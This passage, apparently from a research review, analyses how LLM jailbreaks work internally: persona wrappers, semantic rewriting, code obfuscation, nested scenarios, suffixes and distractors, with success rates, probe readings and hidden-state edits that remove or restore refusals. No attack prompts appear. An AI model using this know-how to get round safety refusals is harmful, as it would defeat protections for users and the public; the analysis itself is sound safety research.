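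The persona result agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that the contrast between harmful and benign requests mostly survived at the request but not where the answer begins. Their evidence is stronger on this point because they put harmful and benign requests in identical wrappers, while *HARC* compares its attacks with plain prompts. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026, first posted in 2024), which covers 25 attack types and 352 harmful requests, also supports the persona result. One of its persona attacks succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B, with little reduction in the harm reading.

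Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, reported a similar pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. For 60 persona, role-play and instruction-override prompts, a measure of how strongly the model distinguished harmful from benign requests peaked at layer 66 of 80 and then fell by 51% before the output. For plain harmful prompts, it fell by only 6% to 13%. This is weak evidence, as Hoffend acknowledges, because the experiment had no benign prompts in jailbreak wrappers. Also, in the published example of a jailbreak, the supposedly benign version is the same request without the wrapper, so the distance between the two prompts measures the effect of the wrapper, not of harm.

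He et al. tested two attacks that automatically evolve jailbreak templates, some of them from human-written ones. In Llama 2 7B, these attacks lowered the refusal head's activation to 0.76 and 0.28 and hardly activated the agreement head. An optimized suffix did almost the opposite in the same model, so the choice of attack must explain some of the variation between results.

### Semantic rewriting

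Rewriting attacks rephrase the request to sound harmless. In *HARC*, the rewritten prompts lowered Llama's harm signal below its level for benign prompts, but the refusal signal stayed active. This combination doesn't fit any of the four cases in the worked example. Hiding the harm should also lower the refusal signal, and it is odd that the model answers while that signal is still high.

Results from He and colleagues suggest that the model may open with a refusal and then help anyway. Some attacks in their study had this effect, and such an attack can succeed even though the refusal signal is high just before the answer. Their rewriting attack also left the refusal head in Llama 2 7B at 0.9997, and when they translated the hidden states of one rewritten prompt into words, they found words of refusal from the middle layers to the last. *HARC* doesn't establish that its rewritten prompts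 worked this way. Its introduction also says that prompts with a suppressed harm signal show no refusal intent, which contradicts the high refusal signal measured for rewriting.

The harm reading also needs caution. The researchers think it went negative because the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded text. But the effect was strongest in layers 0 to 4 and in the last few layers. In the earliest layers, the hidden state has combined little information from the rest of the prompt, so it mostly reflects the token at that position. Chang and colleagues found that the identity of the last token can dominate a harm score, and rewritten requests probably often end differently from the plain requests used to compute the direction. Testing harmless requests rewritten the same way would show how much of the drop comes from style.

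The appendix describes the results for Qwen in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one, the rewritten prompts have moderate to high readings on both signals, and in the other, the harm signal is negative in both models.

Yeo and colleagues found nearly the opposite for rewriting. They took harmful requests that had been paraphrased to look harmless from a public dataset, and asked GPT-4o to make the harm explicit again. Gemma refused 38% of the explicit versions and Llama 42%, and the researchers analyzed only the refused requests. The table lists how much less active the features were in the disguised versions than in the explicit ones.

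| | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, attack succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B, attack failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attack succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attack failed | 10% | 5% |

Yeo and colleagues found that successful rewrites mainly reduced the refusal signal in Llama, whereas *HARC* found that they mainly reduced the harm signal. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict. The attacks differed, because *HARC* used prompts that an attacking model refines over several attempts. The measurements differed even more. Yeo and colleagues drew all their features from those most similar to the refusal direction, so their harm features may miss much of what a harm direction at the end of the request picks up. They also selected pairs in which the model refused the explicit version and answered the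 disguised one. This selection alone makes a large drop in refusal features likely.

Part of the difference between the two models comes from which tokens were measured. Most of the drop in Gemma's harm features occurred at the final chat tokens, where the model is already forming its refusal. Measuring only the request tokens might have made Gemma look more like Llama.

### Code and nested scenarios

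The code attack is the best candidate for a jailbreak that blinds models to harm. *HARC* reports that it suppressed both signals in both models, leaving the prompts close to benign ones. In Llama, the harm signal stayed near zero in every layer.

He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different attack, which puts requests into code. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of *JailbreakScope*, had already described jailbreaks as distorting a model's internal understanding of harmfulness. *JailbreakScope*, which covers the same seven attacks and five models, supports this with probes trained on plain safe and harmful prompts and then applied to attacks. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified the code attack as safe in every layer, along with two attacks that nest the request inside a fictional scenario or an ordinary task such as filling in a table. They classified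 rewritten prompts and one type of evolved template as safe in the early layers but harmful by the final ones.

However, these probes don't clearly measure perception of harm, because they read the last token of the prompt, where refusal and harmfulness are hard to separate. When the researchers translated the directions from two of their three types of probe into words, one end gave words such as "Sure" and the other gave "cannot" and "Sorry". When a probe classifies a harmful prompt as safe, the model may therefore have missed the harm, or it may have recognized the harm but be about to answer anyway. This ambiguity could also explain the rewriting results. If the refusal signal stayed active, as in *HARC*, a probe that mostly tracks refusal would still classify the rewritten prompts as harmful.

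Limited probe accuracy also makes the early layers weak evidence of deception. The probes classified most attacks as safe in about the first ten layers, but in Llama 2 7B they approached 99% accuracy on plain prompts only from around the tenth layer.

He and colleagues also found that attacks with safer probe scores changed the agreement and refusal heads more, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 across the five models. The two measures aren't fully independent, because the researchers identified the heads using words they had chosen with the probe's direction. The measures would probably correlate somewhat even if neither were related to recognizing harm.

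The results for code also vary by model. The refusal head's reading fell to 0.48 in Llama 2 7B but stayed at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B, which other developers made by further training Llama. One of the two nested attacks showed the same contrast, with readings of 0.38 in Llama 2 and 1.00 in Vicuna.

*HARC* measures the harm signal at the end of the request, a position less mixed up with refusal, which strengthens the case for blindness. But the researchers computed their harm direction from ordinary prose, and a model might represent harm in code along a different direction. They suggest including code-format attacks when computing the directions. The comparison also lacks harmless requests in the same code format.

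### Distractors and poems

Ball and colleagues tested attacks on two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Attacks lowered the harm reading in most of the models. The largest drops came from distractors, which mix the request with unrelated material, and from an attack that involves poems. These were not the most successful attacks, and the poem attack worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B.

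The researchers took their main measurement at the tag that ends the user's instruction, where the hidden state can also carry the model's refusal. To address this, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens. The drops were similar but smaller, except in MPT 7B. This makes it less likely that the original result was only a change in refusal, though some of it may have been.

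They describe their evidence as correlational. With distractors, the added text alone could also account for some of the drop.

### Recognition during the answer

After a model starts to answer, its hidden states also reflect the words it has written. *HARC* uses separate harm and refusal directions for this stage, both based on averages over the first 32 tokens of an answer. The harm direction is the difference between harmful and benign answers. The refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful answers to the same kinds of prompt. The researchers obtained these harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from the model.

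For the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals were strong during the answer, about as strong as for plain harmful prompts. Both signals also returned for the code attack, but only to a moderate level. The pattern was similar in Llama and Qwen, except that in the code answers the refusal signal was negative in Llama's late layers and near zero in Qwen's.

In the rewriting case, the harm signal was missing when Llama finished reading the request but strong once it was writing the answer. A harmful answer often states openly what the rewritten request disguised, so the model may have recognized the harm only while writing the answer. The later signal therefore doesn't show that the model had recognized the harm earlier. The weaker signal for code may be partly due to the form of the answer, since the harm direction comes from answers to ordinary requests.

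The strength of the signals is also easy to overestimate. The main plots show each type of prompt at the token where its reading peaks, which makes the signals look stronger than an average over the answer would. In Qwen, the two answer directions are only about 46° apart at layer 27, compared with 74° in Llama, so a high reading on one tends to come with a high reading on the other. *HARC* also describes code answers as distinct from benign ones in its main analysis, but as benign-like in its discussion of limitations.

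### One mechanism or several

Ball and colleagues found some evidence that different attacks share a mechanism. They computed a "jailbreak vector" from the hidden states of one class of attack, and steering with it made attacks from other, quite different classes less effective. They suggest that the attacks may work by reducing perceived harmfulness.

Other results suggest that jailbreaks work through several mechanisms. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025) collected 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict which would succeed. The probes did well on the kinds of attack they were trained on, but their accuracy transferred only to attacks in the same family. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, object to explaining all jailbreaks by the same change in harmfulness or refusal,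 and instead try to explain individual attacks.

Both sides could be partly right. Attacks may interfere with recognition or refusal in different ways, but in the end each has to make an answer more likely than a refusal. A vector that captures this last step could work against many kinds of attack, even if only some of them hide the harm from the model.

The table summarizes the readings, nearly all of which come from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

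| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | Unchanged within the request, uncertain at later tokens | Fell sharply in Qwen 1.8B, but the main refusal head held steady in Llama 2 7B | Moderate for refusal, with a random-string control but only one suffix; weak for harm at later tokens |
| Framing phrase after the request | Unchanged within the request | Fell in two models | Moderate, though based on selected features |
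| Pre-written opening of the answer | Intact | Unchanged before the opening | Moderate for harm, from one small model |
| Persona or role-play | Largely intact | Fell, less clearly in Qwen2.5 7B | Strongest, because Chowdhury and colleagues used matched requests in identical wrappers |
| Semantic rewriting | Fell in *HARC*, but hardly changed in Llama for Yeo and colleagues | Stayed active in *HARC*, but fell for Yeo and colleagues | Conflicting, even for the same model |
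| Code obfuscation | Fell | Fell in most models | Moderate, without harmless requests in the same code format |
| Nested scenario | Unclear | Fell in most models | Weak for harm, because the probes mix harm with refusal |
| Distractors and poems | Fell in most models | Not measured separately | Weak to moderate, with smaller drops in the check across all tokens |

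## Whether successful attacks are those that hide the harm

A wrapper can lower the average harm signal and raise the success rate without the first effect causing the second. If attacks work by hiding the harm, then among harmful requests in similar wrappers, the successful ones should have the lowest harm signals inside the model. Most of the studies of attack types can't test this. *HARC*, for example, measured the signal only in attacks that had succeeded. Ball and colleagues compared whole types of attack and found no clear relationship between how far a type lowered the harm signal and how often it worked.

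Luo and colleagues compared individual requests by giving Llama 3.1 8B 100 harmful and 100 benign goals from a public benchmark, each once plainly and once in a wrapper. The five kinds of wrapper were a fictional role, a claim of authority, a simulated model without filters, a ready-made opening for the answer, and a research pretext. Each kind covered 20 harmful and 20 benign goals. Llama wrote real answers, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled each one as harmful or not.

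### The harm score before and after wrapping

Luo and colleagues computed their harm score from attention rather than from a direction in the hidden states. They inserted three learned vectors at a fixed place in the system prompt and measured how strongly 20 attention heads attended to them from the last input token. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful requests from another dataset turned these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. They froze the classifier before the experiment and left the vectors out when Llama wrote its answers.

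Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers from 5% to 27%. Meanwhile, the score's AUROC for harmful against benign requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Inverting the earlier formula for AUROC gives

d' = √2 × z(AUROC),

which is about 2.15 for the plain requests and 1.21 for the wrapped ones. The wrapped requests therefore kept about 56% of the separation.

This conversion assumes that harmful and benign scores form bell curves with equal variances, if necessary after stretching the scale, which doesn't affect AUROC. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the formula for unequal variances:

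AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)).

Here the benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the harmful scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. If σ were 1.67, as in the earlier example of unequal variances, the distance between the means would be 2.96 before wrapping and 1.66 after. The second distance would still be 56% of the first, provided that wrapping didn't change σ. But if wrapping had raised σ from 1 to 2.3, AUROC would have fallen just as far with no change in μ.

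The average scores did change, however. Luo and colleagues report a wrapper effect of −0.094, which is the average of the changes for benign and harmful requests, and an interaction of −0.257, which is the difference between those changes. The first number looks like a common shift that made every request seem tamer, and the second like a loss of separation. Writing b for the change in benign requests and h for the change in harmful ones,

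(b + h)/2 = −0.094  and  h − b = −0.257,

so b is about +0.03 and h about −0.22, and −0.094 is only the average of two unlike changes. The gap between the average scores shrank from 0.65 to 0.39, which, as noted earlier, is closer to blindness than to a common shift.

### Which requests succeeded

Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 got harmful answers. The harm score's AUROC for success against failure was 0.220, so a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure only 22% of the time. Luo and colleagues call this ranking reversed, because anyone using a harm score to catch jailbreaks would want the successful ones to score highest. But if attacks work by hiding harm, we would expect successful ones to score lower than failed ones.

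The ranking matters for a filter that blocks high scores. At a threshold that blocks about 5% of benign requests, the filter stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks (31 of 73) but only 14.8% of the successful ones (4 of 27). That is still better than blocking 5% of requests at random, which would have stopped one or two of the successful attacks. The researchers estimate that 53% of the successful attacks that got past the filter would have done so even without a wrapper, and that another 23% got past because the wrapper lowered their scores.

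The successful requests didn't look entirely benign either. The AUROC of 0.803 for all wrapped harmful requests is a weighted average of the values for successes and failures. If scores vary equally within all three groups, the two AUROCs imply that the successes scored about 0.5 standard deviations above the benign requests and the failures about 1.6.

But lower scores among the successes don't show that the wrappers hid anything. Even if the attack only raised the threshold, the requests a model answers have weaker evidence of harm than those it refuses, as in the worked example. Successes can score lower even when the score only loosely tracks the model's evidence. If a model answers the 27% of harmful requests with the weakest evidence, a score that correlates at 0.6 with that evidence will have an AUROC for success of about 0.21.

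Luo and colleagues make a similar point about individual attention heads. Across 1,024 heads, the better a head separated harmful from benign requests, the more strongly it ranked failed attacks above successful ones, with a correlation of −0.85. A simulation in which requests succeeded because their overall score was low gave −0.71, so low overall scores alone could explain most of the pattern.

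The plain requests also suggest that the wrappers didn't create the reversed ranking. Five harmful requests got harmful answers without any wrapper, and they too scored lower than the rest, with an AUROC of 0.128.

A more direct test uses the change in each request's score from its plain to its wrapped version. Llama gave no harmful answer to 95 of the requests when asked plainly, and wrapping turned 23 of these into successes. The wrapped score ranked those 23 against the other 72 with an AUROC of 0.254. The change in score had an AUROC of only 0.421, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although it should have done well if the successful attacks were those that hid the harm.

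This comparison may be biased against the blindness explanation. A request with a high plain score can drop more, but it may also still look harmful afterwards, and these two effects would partly cancel out. Luo and colleagues also ran a regression that held constant the plain score, the plain outcome and the kind of wrapper, and found that requests with lower wrapped scores still succeeded more often. Between two requests with the same plain score, the one with the lower wrapped score had the larger drop, so the size of the drop probably helps predict success.

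Scores from another model suggest that much of the ranking comes from the prompts themselves. The same kind of score computed in Qwen2.5 7B predicted successful attacks on Llama with an AUROC of 0.172, at least as well as Llama's own score did. Qwen's internal activity can't affect Llama's answers, so both scores probably reflect something about the prompt, such as how borderline the goal is or which wrapper surrounds it. Two of the five kinds of wrapper produced 21 of the 27 successes, and when the researchers centered the scores within each kind, the AUROC moved from 0.220 to 0.333.

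Luck and labeling errors are less likely explanations. When Llama answered each request five more times with random sampling, the AUROC stayed between 0.20 and 0.25, depending on how the researchers combined the answers. A second judge counted 14 successes, all among the original 27, and the AUROC was again 0.220.

The ranking was weaker for some other attacks. Among seven published attacks on Llama, the AUROC ranged from 0.19 for an optimized suffix to 0.48 for both a rewriting attack and one that fills the prompt with examples. The suffix raised the success rate only from 11% to 17%, so many of its successes may have been requests that Llama would have answered without it.

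### What the score measures

A separate classifier produces Luo and colleagues' score from attention weights, so the score is not Llama's own judgment of harm. The experiment also doesn't show that Llama uses those weights to decide whether to refuse. Longer prompts leave less attention for the inserted vectors. Wrapping cut the system prompt's share of attention from 0.383 to 0.225, but the ranking stayed reversed when the researchers corrected for this.

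A bigger problem is where the score is measured. It uses attention from the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states group by refusal more than by harmfulness. If the score partly measures whether the model is about to refuse, it will be lower when the model doesn't refuse. A harm signal measured at the end of the request would be less open to this objection.

The score no longer separated harmful from benign requests when Luo and colleagues put both into simple encodings (AUROC 0.50 to 0.52). When they encoded only the harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89, because the encoding itself revealed which requests were harmful. A small model may be unable to read the encoded text at all, which could explain why the first result looks like complete blindness to harm.

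Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested whether models understood harmful requests separately from whether they refused them. Ten open models received requests in Arabic written with Latin letters, in transliterated Hindi, or in English with digits replacing some letters. To test understanding, Bin Safi offered four candidate meanings and measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, which left no opportunity to refuse. The models refused more often when they could recover a request's meaning (18.0%) than when they couldn't (8.1%), but they still didn't refuse most of the requests they could understand.

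Few of these lost refusals were successful jailbreaks. On average, the models refused 93.2% of requests in Arabic script and 25.4% of those in Latin letters, but 64.2% of their responses to the Latin versions were off topic. Specific harmful content appeared in only 1.0% of all 12,000 responses. A model that can pick the right meaning from a list may still fail to work out that meaning when answering normally. When Bin Safi had models decode the request first and then answer the decoded version, refusals rose in 11 of 15 tests. For many of these requests, then, the models failed at decoding the text, before any judgment of harm.

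*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a strong harm signal in harmful requests that diffusion language models answered. These models fill in a whole answer over several passes instead of writing one token after another. A harmfulness classifier gave these requests a median score of 0.9984, compared with 0.0079 for benign requests that the models refused. This is evidence against complete blindness in those models, but a median so close to 1 leaves open whether the answered requests scored lower than harmful requests that the models refused. The classifier may also have partly detected refusal, since a tenth of the refused benign requests scored above 0.917.

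### Training a readout on success

To predict success, a researcher can train a classifier directly on whether attacks succeed. Luo and colleagues did this with the same internal features, always testing on goals left out of training. The classifier's AUROC for success among wrapped harmful requests was 0.930, and 0.875 when they also held out the kind of wrapper.

Reversing the original harm score would give 0.780, and using only the success rate of each kind of wrapper gives about 0.77. Llama's internal state before it starts to answer therefore seems to contain extra information about the outcome. Under the second judge's labels, with only 14 successes, the researchers could no longer distinguish this information from differences between wrappers. The extra information might be the refusal signal. If so, a weakened link or a raised threshold could explain the result as well as blindness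 could, and success labels don't show which explanation is right.

The result on an unseen kind of wrapper is also limited, because all five kinds were fixed templates around the same goals. The attacks in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* differed more from one another, and the average accuracy of its probes on a held-out attack was typically below 70%. Many probes did worse than guessing, which suggests that some features that accompany success in one attack accompany failure in another.

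Readouts of this kind are only as accurate as their labels. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked the labels from two standard tests of harmful output by hand and found that they did not reliably track actionable harm. The researchers therefore counted how many attack prompts their detectors caught, not how many harmful answers they prevented. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* used the grader from one of these tests, although it found high agreement with human judgments. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to specify whether success means a policy violation, a missing refusal, useful help or a completed task. A classifier trained on missing refusals would count most of the off-topic responses in Bin Safi's experiment as successes.

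Signals from the model's output don't determine whether a jailbreak succeeds either. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) computed one such signal from output scores, and it leaned toward compliance in 92.3% of successful jailbreaks but also in 49.7% of failed ones.

### The same attack under different system prompts

An attack's success can depend heavily on text that the attacker didn't write. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack prompts fixed and varied only the system prompt, using a default state and five personality descriptions. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of 50 harmful requests in the default state and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. Without an attack, none of the requests succeeded under any of the system prompts.

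The researchers then examined Llama 2 13B, where the same kind of attack succeeded on 6% to 38% of the requests, depending on the system prompt. They trained a linear probe to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones using the hidden state at the last input token, then averaged the probe's output for each system prompt. The six averages had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rates.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the probe's direction, which Park and colleagues call "refusal-related", came from training on the outcomes of these same attacks. A probe that predicts individual successes well will almost automatically have higher average readings where more attacks succeed. The same 50 requests also appeared under every system prompt, and unlike Luo and colleagues, Park and colleagues don't appear to have kept each request entirely in either the training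 or the test data.

A fairer test used 15 role prompts that ordinary users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a philosophy tutor. The probe had not trained on any of them. Its AUROC for individual outcomes was 0.890, and the correlation between its average reading and the success rate fell to 0.61, which accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rate between role prompts. The direction therefore has some predictive value beyond its training prompts, though Park and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect the style of the prompts. On the original prompts, the probe's AUROC was already 0.971 at layer 4, compared with 0.976 at layer 16. This also suggests an effect of style, because a hidden state that early has usually combined little information from the rest of the prompt.

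The attack text was the same in every state, so it can't by itself explain why the success rates differed. But Park and colleagues didn't test any harmless requests, so their results can't show whether the system prompts changed sensitivity, the refusal threshold or both.

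## Testing causes by editing hidden states

A reading of a model's hidden state can predict which attacks succeed without affecting the answer. Luo and colleagues' score, for example, came from Qwen2.5 but predicted which attacks succeeded on Llama. Even a reading from the attacked model may not capture a cause of its answer, because the jailbreak wrapper may change the reading and the answer separately. To test for a cause, researchers keep the prompt the same, change the hidden state while the model runs, and see whether the answer changes.

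### Three kinds of edit

The simplest edit is steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the hidden state at a chosen strength. Every request gets the same vector, so the distance between the harmful and harmless averages at that layer stays the same. In signal detection terms, steering acts like lowering the refusal threshold or shifting harmful and harmless requests equally. It can therefore restore refusals whether the attack blinded the model to harm or shifted its threshold.

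The second edit subtracts the hidden state's projection onto a direction, as Arditi and colleagues did to stop refusals. Researchers can also vary the edit's strength. A strength of 1 removes the component along the direction, and higher strengths reverse it. In the earlier two-number example, a strength of 2 would change the score of the state (2, 3) from 3.6 to −3.6, which pushes the model away from refusing.

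The third edit replaces part of the model's computation with the same part from another run. A researcher might run one request with and without a fictional scenario, save an attention head's output from the run without it, and insert that output into the other run. Each request receives its own saved output, so replacement can restore a difference between harmful and harmless requests that adding a constant cannot. But the saved output reflects every difference between the two prompts, including length and wording.

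Each edit needs a control to test whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer. When researchers edit along a direction, the usual control is a random direction of the same length. An edit can outperform this control fairly easily, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. When researchers edit attention heads, they also edit an equal number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), editing eight selected heads in Llama 3 8B raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 95%, while editing random heads had no substantial effect.

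Researchers should also apply the same edit to harmless requests, because an edit that makes a model refuse everything has not restored its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### What role-play leaves intact

Chowdhury and colleagues both read and edited hidden states in their study of role-play, which covered Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each. Their four wrappers presented the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests without a wrapper, depending on the model and benchmark, and 0% to 10.4% with one, averaged over the four wrappers.

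The researchers then measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and benign requests survived the wrapper. At each layer, they took the difference of means between harmful and benign requests. Write r for this difference without the wrapper and δ for the difference with it. Their score is

(δ · r) / (r · r).

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without the wrapper, and 0 means nothing remains along that direction. If the plain difference is (3, 4) and the wrapped one is (4, 2), the score is (12 + 8)/25 = 0.8. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score "harmfulness retention" when it is computed at the tokens of the request, and "refusal transfer" when it is computed at the fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn.

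They considered only harmful requests that the model refused without a wrapper, and divided them by whether the model still refused them inside one. The table gives the ranges across models for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers. It leaves out Qwen3, which refused none of the wrapped requests and so had only one group.

| | Harmfulness retention | Refusal transfer |
|---|---|---|
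| Wrapper ended the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Refusal survived | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

Harmfulness retention at the request itself was about the same for successful and failed wrappers, so the successful ones had not hidden more of the harm there. The two groups differed where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call the drop between these two positions "safety-relay attenuation", which resembles case D, the weakened link.

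The same pattern held on HarmBench, where refusal transfer was 0.17 to 0.25 when the wrapper ended the refusal and 0.35 to 0.40 when it did not. It also held for Llama 3.1 70B under the one wrapper tested on that model. Some groups of surviving refusals were very small, with only four requests for Llama under the academic wrapper, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded groups of fewer than 20 and measured both outcomes against the same reference.

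### What the scores leave open

The scores measure the distance between two averages, whereas d' also depends on the spread around them. If a long wrapper made all the hidden states at the start of the answer more alike, the distance could shrink while d' barely fell. Subtracting one average from the other also cancels any change that affects both kinds of request equally, so the scores cannot show whether role-play also made every request look less harmful, as in case C, or raised the threshold, as in case B.

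Part of the result was inevitable because the wrappers put their task and rules after the request, where they couldn't affect the request's hidden states. The persona and scenario came before the request and could have changed the reading there, so the reading's high retention is still informative.

Chowdhury and colleagues' plain prompts for Llama and Qwen also included a standard system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, so some of the change could come from losing that message rather than from adding the wrapper. Gemma's prompt format has no place for a system message, so neither version included one, and Gemma still showed retention of 0.80 and transfer of 0.11.

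The refusal rates themselves give mixed evidence. In Llama, the historical wrapper cut the refusal rate from 87.9% to 13.3% on harmful AdvBench requests and from 1.9% to 0.8% on benign ones. With the log-linear correction, d' fell from 3.2 to 1.3 while −z(F) rose only from 2.1 to 2.4, which fits a weakened link better than a raised threshold. But these estimates rest on about ten benign refusals before wrapping and four after. In Gemma, the same wrapper raised −z(F) from 0.9 to 2.4 and d' from 1.0 to 1.2, which looks like a raised threshold or a common shift.

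Gemma's labels are doubtful, however. Its refusal rate for plain AdvBench requests was 52.7% according to a keyword screen, but 98.8% when a language model judged new answers to about half of the requests. The screen probably missed many refusals, and it also determined which requests went into each group for the hidden-state comparison.

### Repairing and removing the contrast

To test whether the weakened contrast affects the model's answer, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the hidden states at the opening tokens of the assistant's turn. For harmful requests inside a wrapper, their "repair" added back r − δ, the difference between the plain and wrapped contrasts. With the best layer and strength, Llama refused all the harmful requests that each wrapper had previously got it to answer, on both benchmarks. Repair was less consistent on Qwen3, raising refusals by 99.2 percentage points under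 the security-exercise wrapper but by only 0.2 points under the military one.

The opposite edit subtracted the projection onto the plain contrast from the hidden states of harmful requests without a wrapper. The largest effect was in Qwen2.5 at a strength of 2, where 96.8% of the requests it had refused no longer got a refusal. Every model's strongest result came at a strength of 2 or more, so these results show the effect of reversing the component, which is a harsher intervention than deleting it. Qwen3 was again an exception, and its refusal rate on AdvBench fell by at most 6.4 points.

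The researchers call these experiments exploratory because they built and tested the directions on the same requests, then picked the best of many layers and strengths. The 100% figures show that these hidden states can control refusal, but probably overstate how well the same edit would work on new requests.

The repair experiments covered only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the model would also start refusing harmless ones, but a related set of edits does. For these edits, the researchers divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a suffix with the task and rules. Averaged across three models, each part alone raised the share of harmful requests that got harmful help only slightly, by 3.7 to 12.5 percentage points from a base of 13.9%. The scenario and suffix together raised it to 65.8%.

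The researchers then shifted the hidden states of prompts containing both a scenario and a suffix toward the average hidden state of prompts containing only the suffix. They built these edits from one set of requests and tested them on another.

| | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Change in refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59.2 points | +33.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | +74.6 points | +87.4 points |

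The edit increased Gemma's refusals of benign requests even more than its refusals of harmful ones. It made the model more likely to refuse, but did not restore the distinction between harmful and benign requests that the wrapper had weakened. The edit would have looked like a complete repair if the researchers had checked only the harmful requests.

### Replacing attention heads

Replacement gave a more selective result. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues chose three attention heads in a middle layer. For each request in the security-exercise wrapper, they replaced these heads' outputs at the start of the answer with those from the same prompt without the scenario. Over 258 request pairs, compliance with harmful requests fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), and refusals of them rose by 62.8 points. Refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points.

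Two groups of three random heads from the same layer did not reproduce the effect. One raised harmful compliance by 0.4 points and the other by 16.3. A third random group cut it by 37.2 points, but it included one of the three chosen heads. On a smaller set of requests, that head alone had accounted for more than half of the trio's effect.

In the same model, wrapper and scenario, one constant shift raised refusals by 77.5 points for harmful requests and 67.1 points for benign ones. Replacing the heads had nearly as large an effect on harmful requests but almost none on benign ones. Case D predicts this difference, because the heads' outputs would restore information about each request that the scenario had kept from influencing the decision.

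Jailbreaks could still work by raising the refusal threshold. If benign requests lie far below the threshold, the model would still answer them after a moderate lowering. The benign control was also poor. Before any edit, only 14.3% of the benign responses were useful, 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and the judge labeled 31.4% as harmful. The benign refusal rate can therefore stay unchanged just because the model keeps writing nonsense.

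Inserting the heads' outputs in the other direction, from the prompt with the scenario into the prompt without it, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so the heads influence the answer but don't account for the scenario's whole effect. The researchers chose the heads before the final test, but 230 of the 258 request pairs had appeared in earlier analyses that could have guided that choice.

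They also tried and failed to trace the route from these heads to the answer. If a later component carries the effect, restoring that component's original output should weaken it. Restoring one candidate cut the reduction in harmful compliance from 40.6 to 28.1 points, but restoring a neighboring layer as a control had the same effect. The experiments also don't show whether the heads act through the contrast that refusal transfer measures. Case D is the best explanation of the role-play results so far, but the link it describes has not been located.

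### A blank image after the request

In most models tested in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, the blank image comes after the request, so the hidden states at the request tokens are identical with and without it. The image therefore cannot have caused blindness or a common shift at those tokens. Refusal still changed clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order.

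The researchers then blocked every position after the image from attending to the image's tokens, but left those tokens in the prompt. The table gives refusal rates for three models with text only, with the image, and with the image blocked. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

| | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | −z(F) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B, text | 42.6% | 93.9% | 0.19 | 1.73 |
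| with image | 19.9% | 67.9% | 0.85 | 1.31 |
| image blocked | 52.7% | 96.0% | −0.07 | 1.68 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, text | 20.0% | 61.1% | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| with image | 4.6% | 29.2% | 1.68 | 1.14 |
| image blocked | 9.1% | 55.0% | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed, text | 54.3% | 87.0% | −0.11 | 1.02 |
| with image | 67.8% | 95.6% | −0.46 | 1.24 |
| image blocked | 62.5% | 91.0% | −0.32 | 1.02 |

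In all three models, blocking the image moved the threshold, measured by −z(F), back toward its text-only value, and in MiMo-VL it moved past that value. MiMo-VL receives the image after the request, so the content of a fully blocked image can't reach the answer. The overshoot must therefore come from the block itself or from the image tokens pushing later tokens to new positions, and the researchers had no control to separate the two. The LLaVA models receive the image before the request, so blocking it doesn't show whether the image acted on the request or on the final tokens.

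In a fourth model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the image raised refusals of harmless requests from 46 to 82 out of 100, and the block lowered them to 55. The result for a fifth model, Kimi-VL, was unclear.

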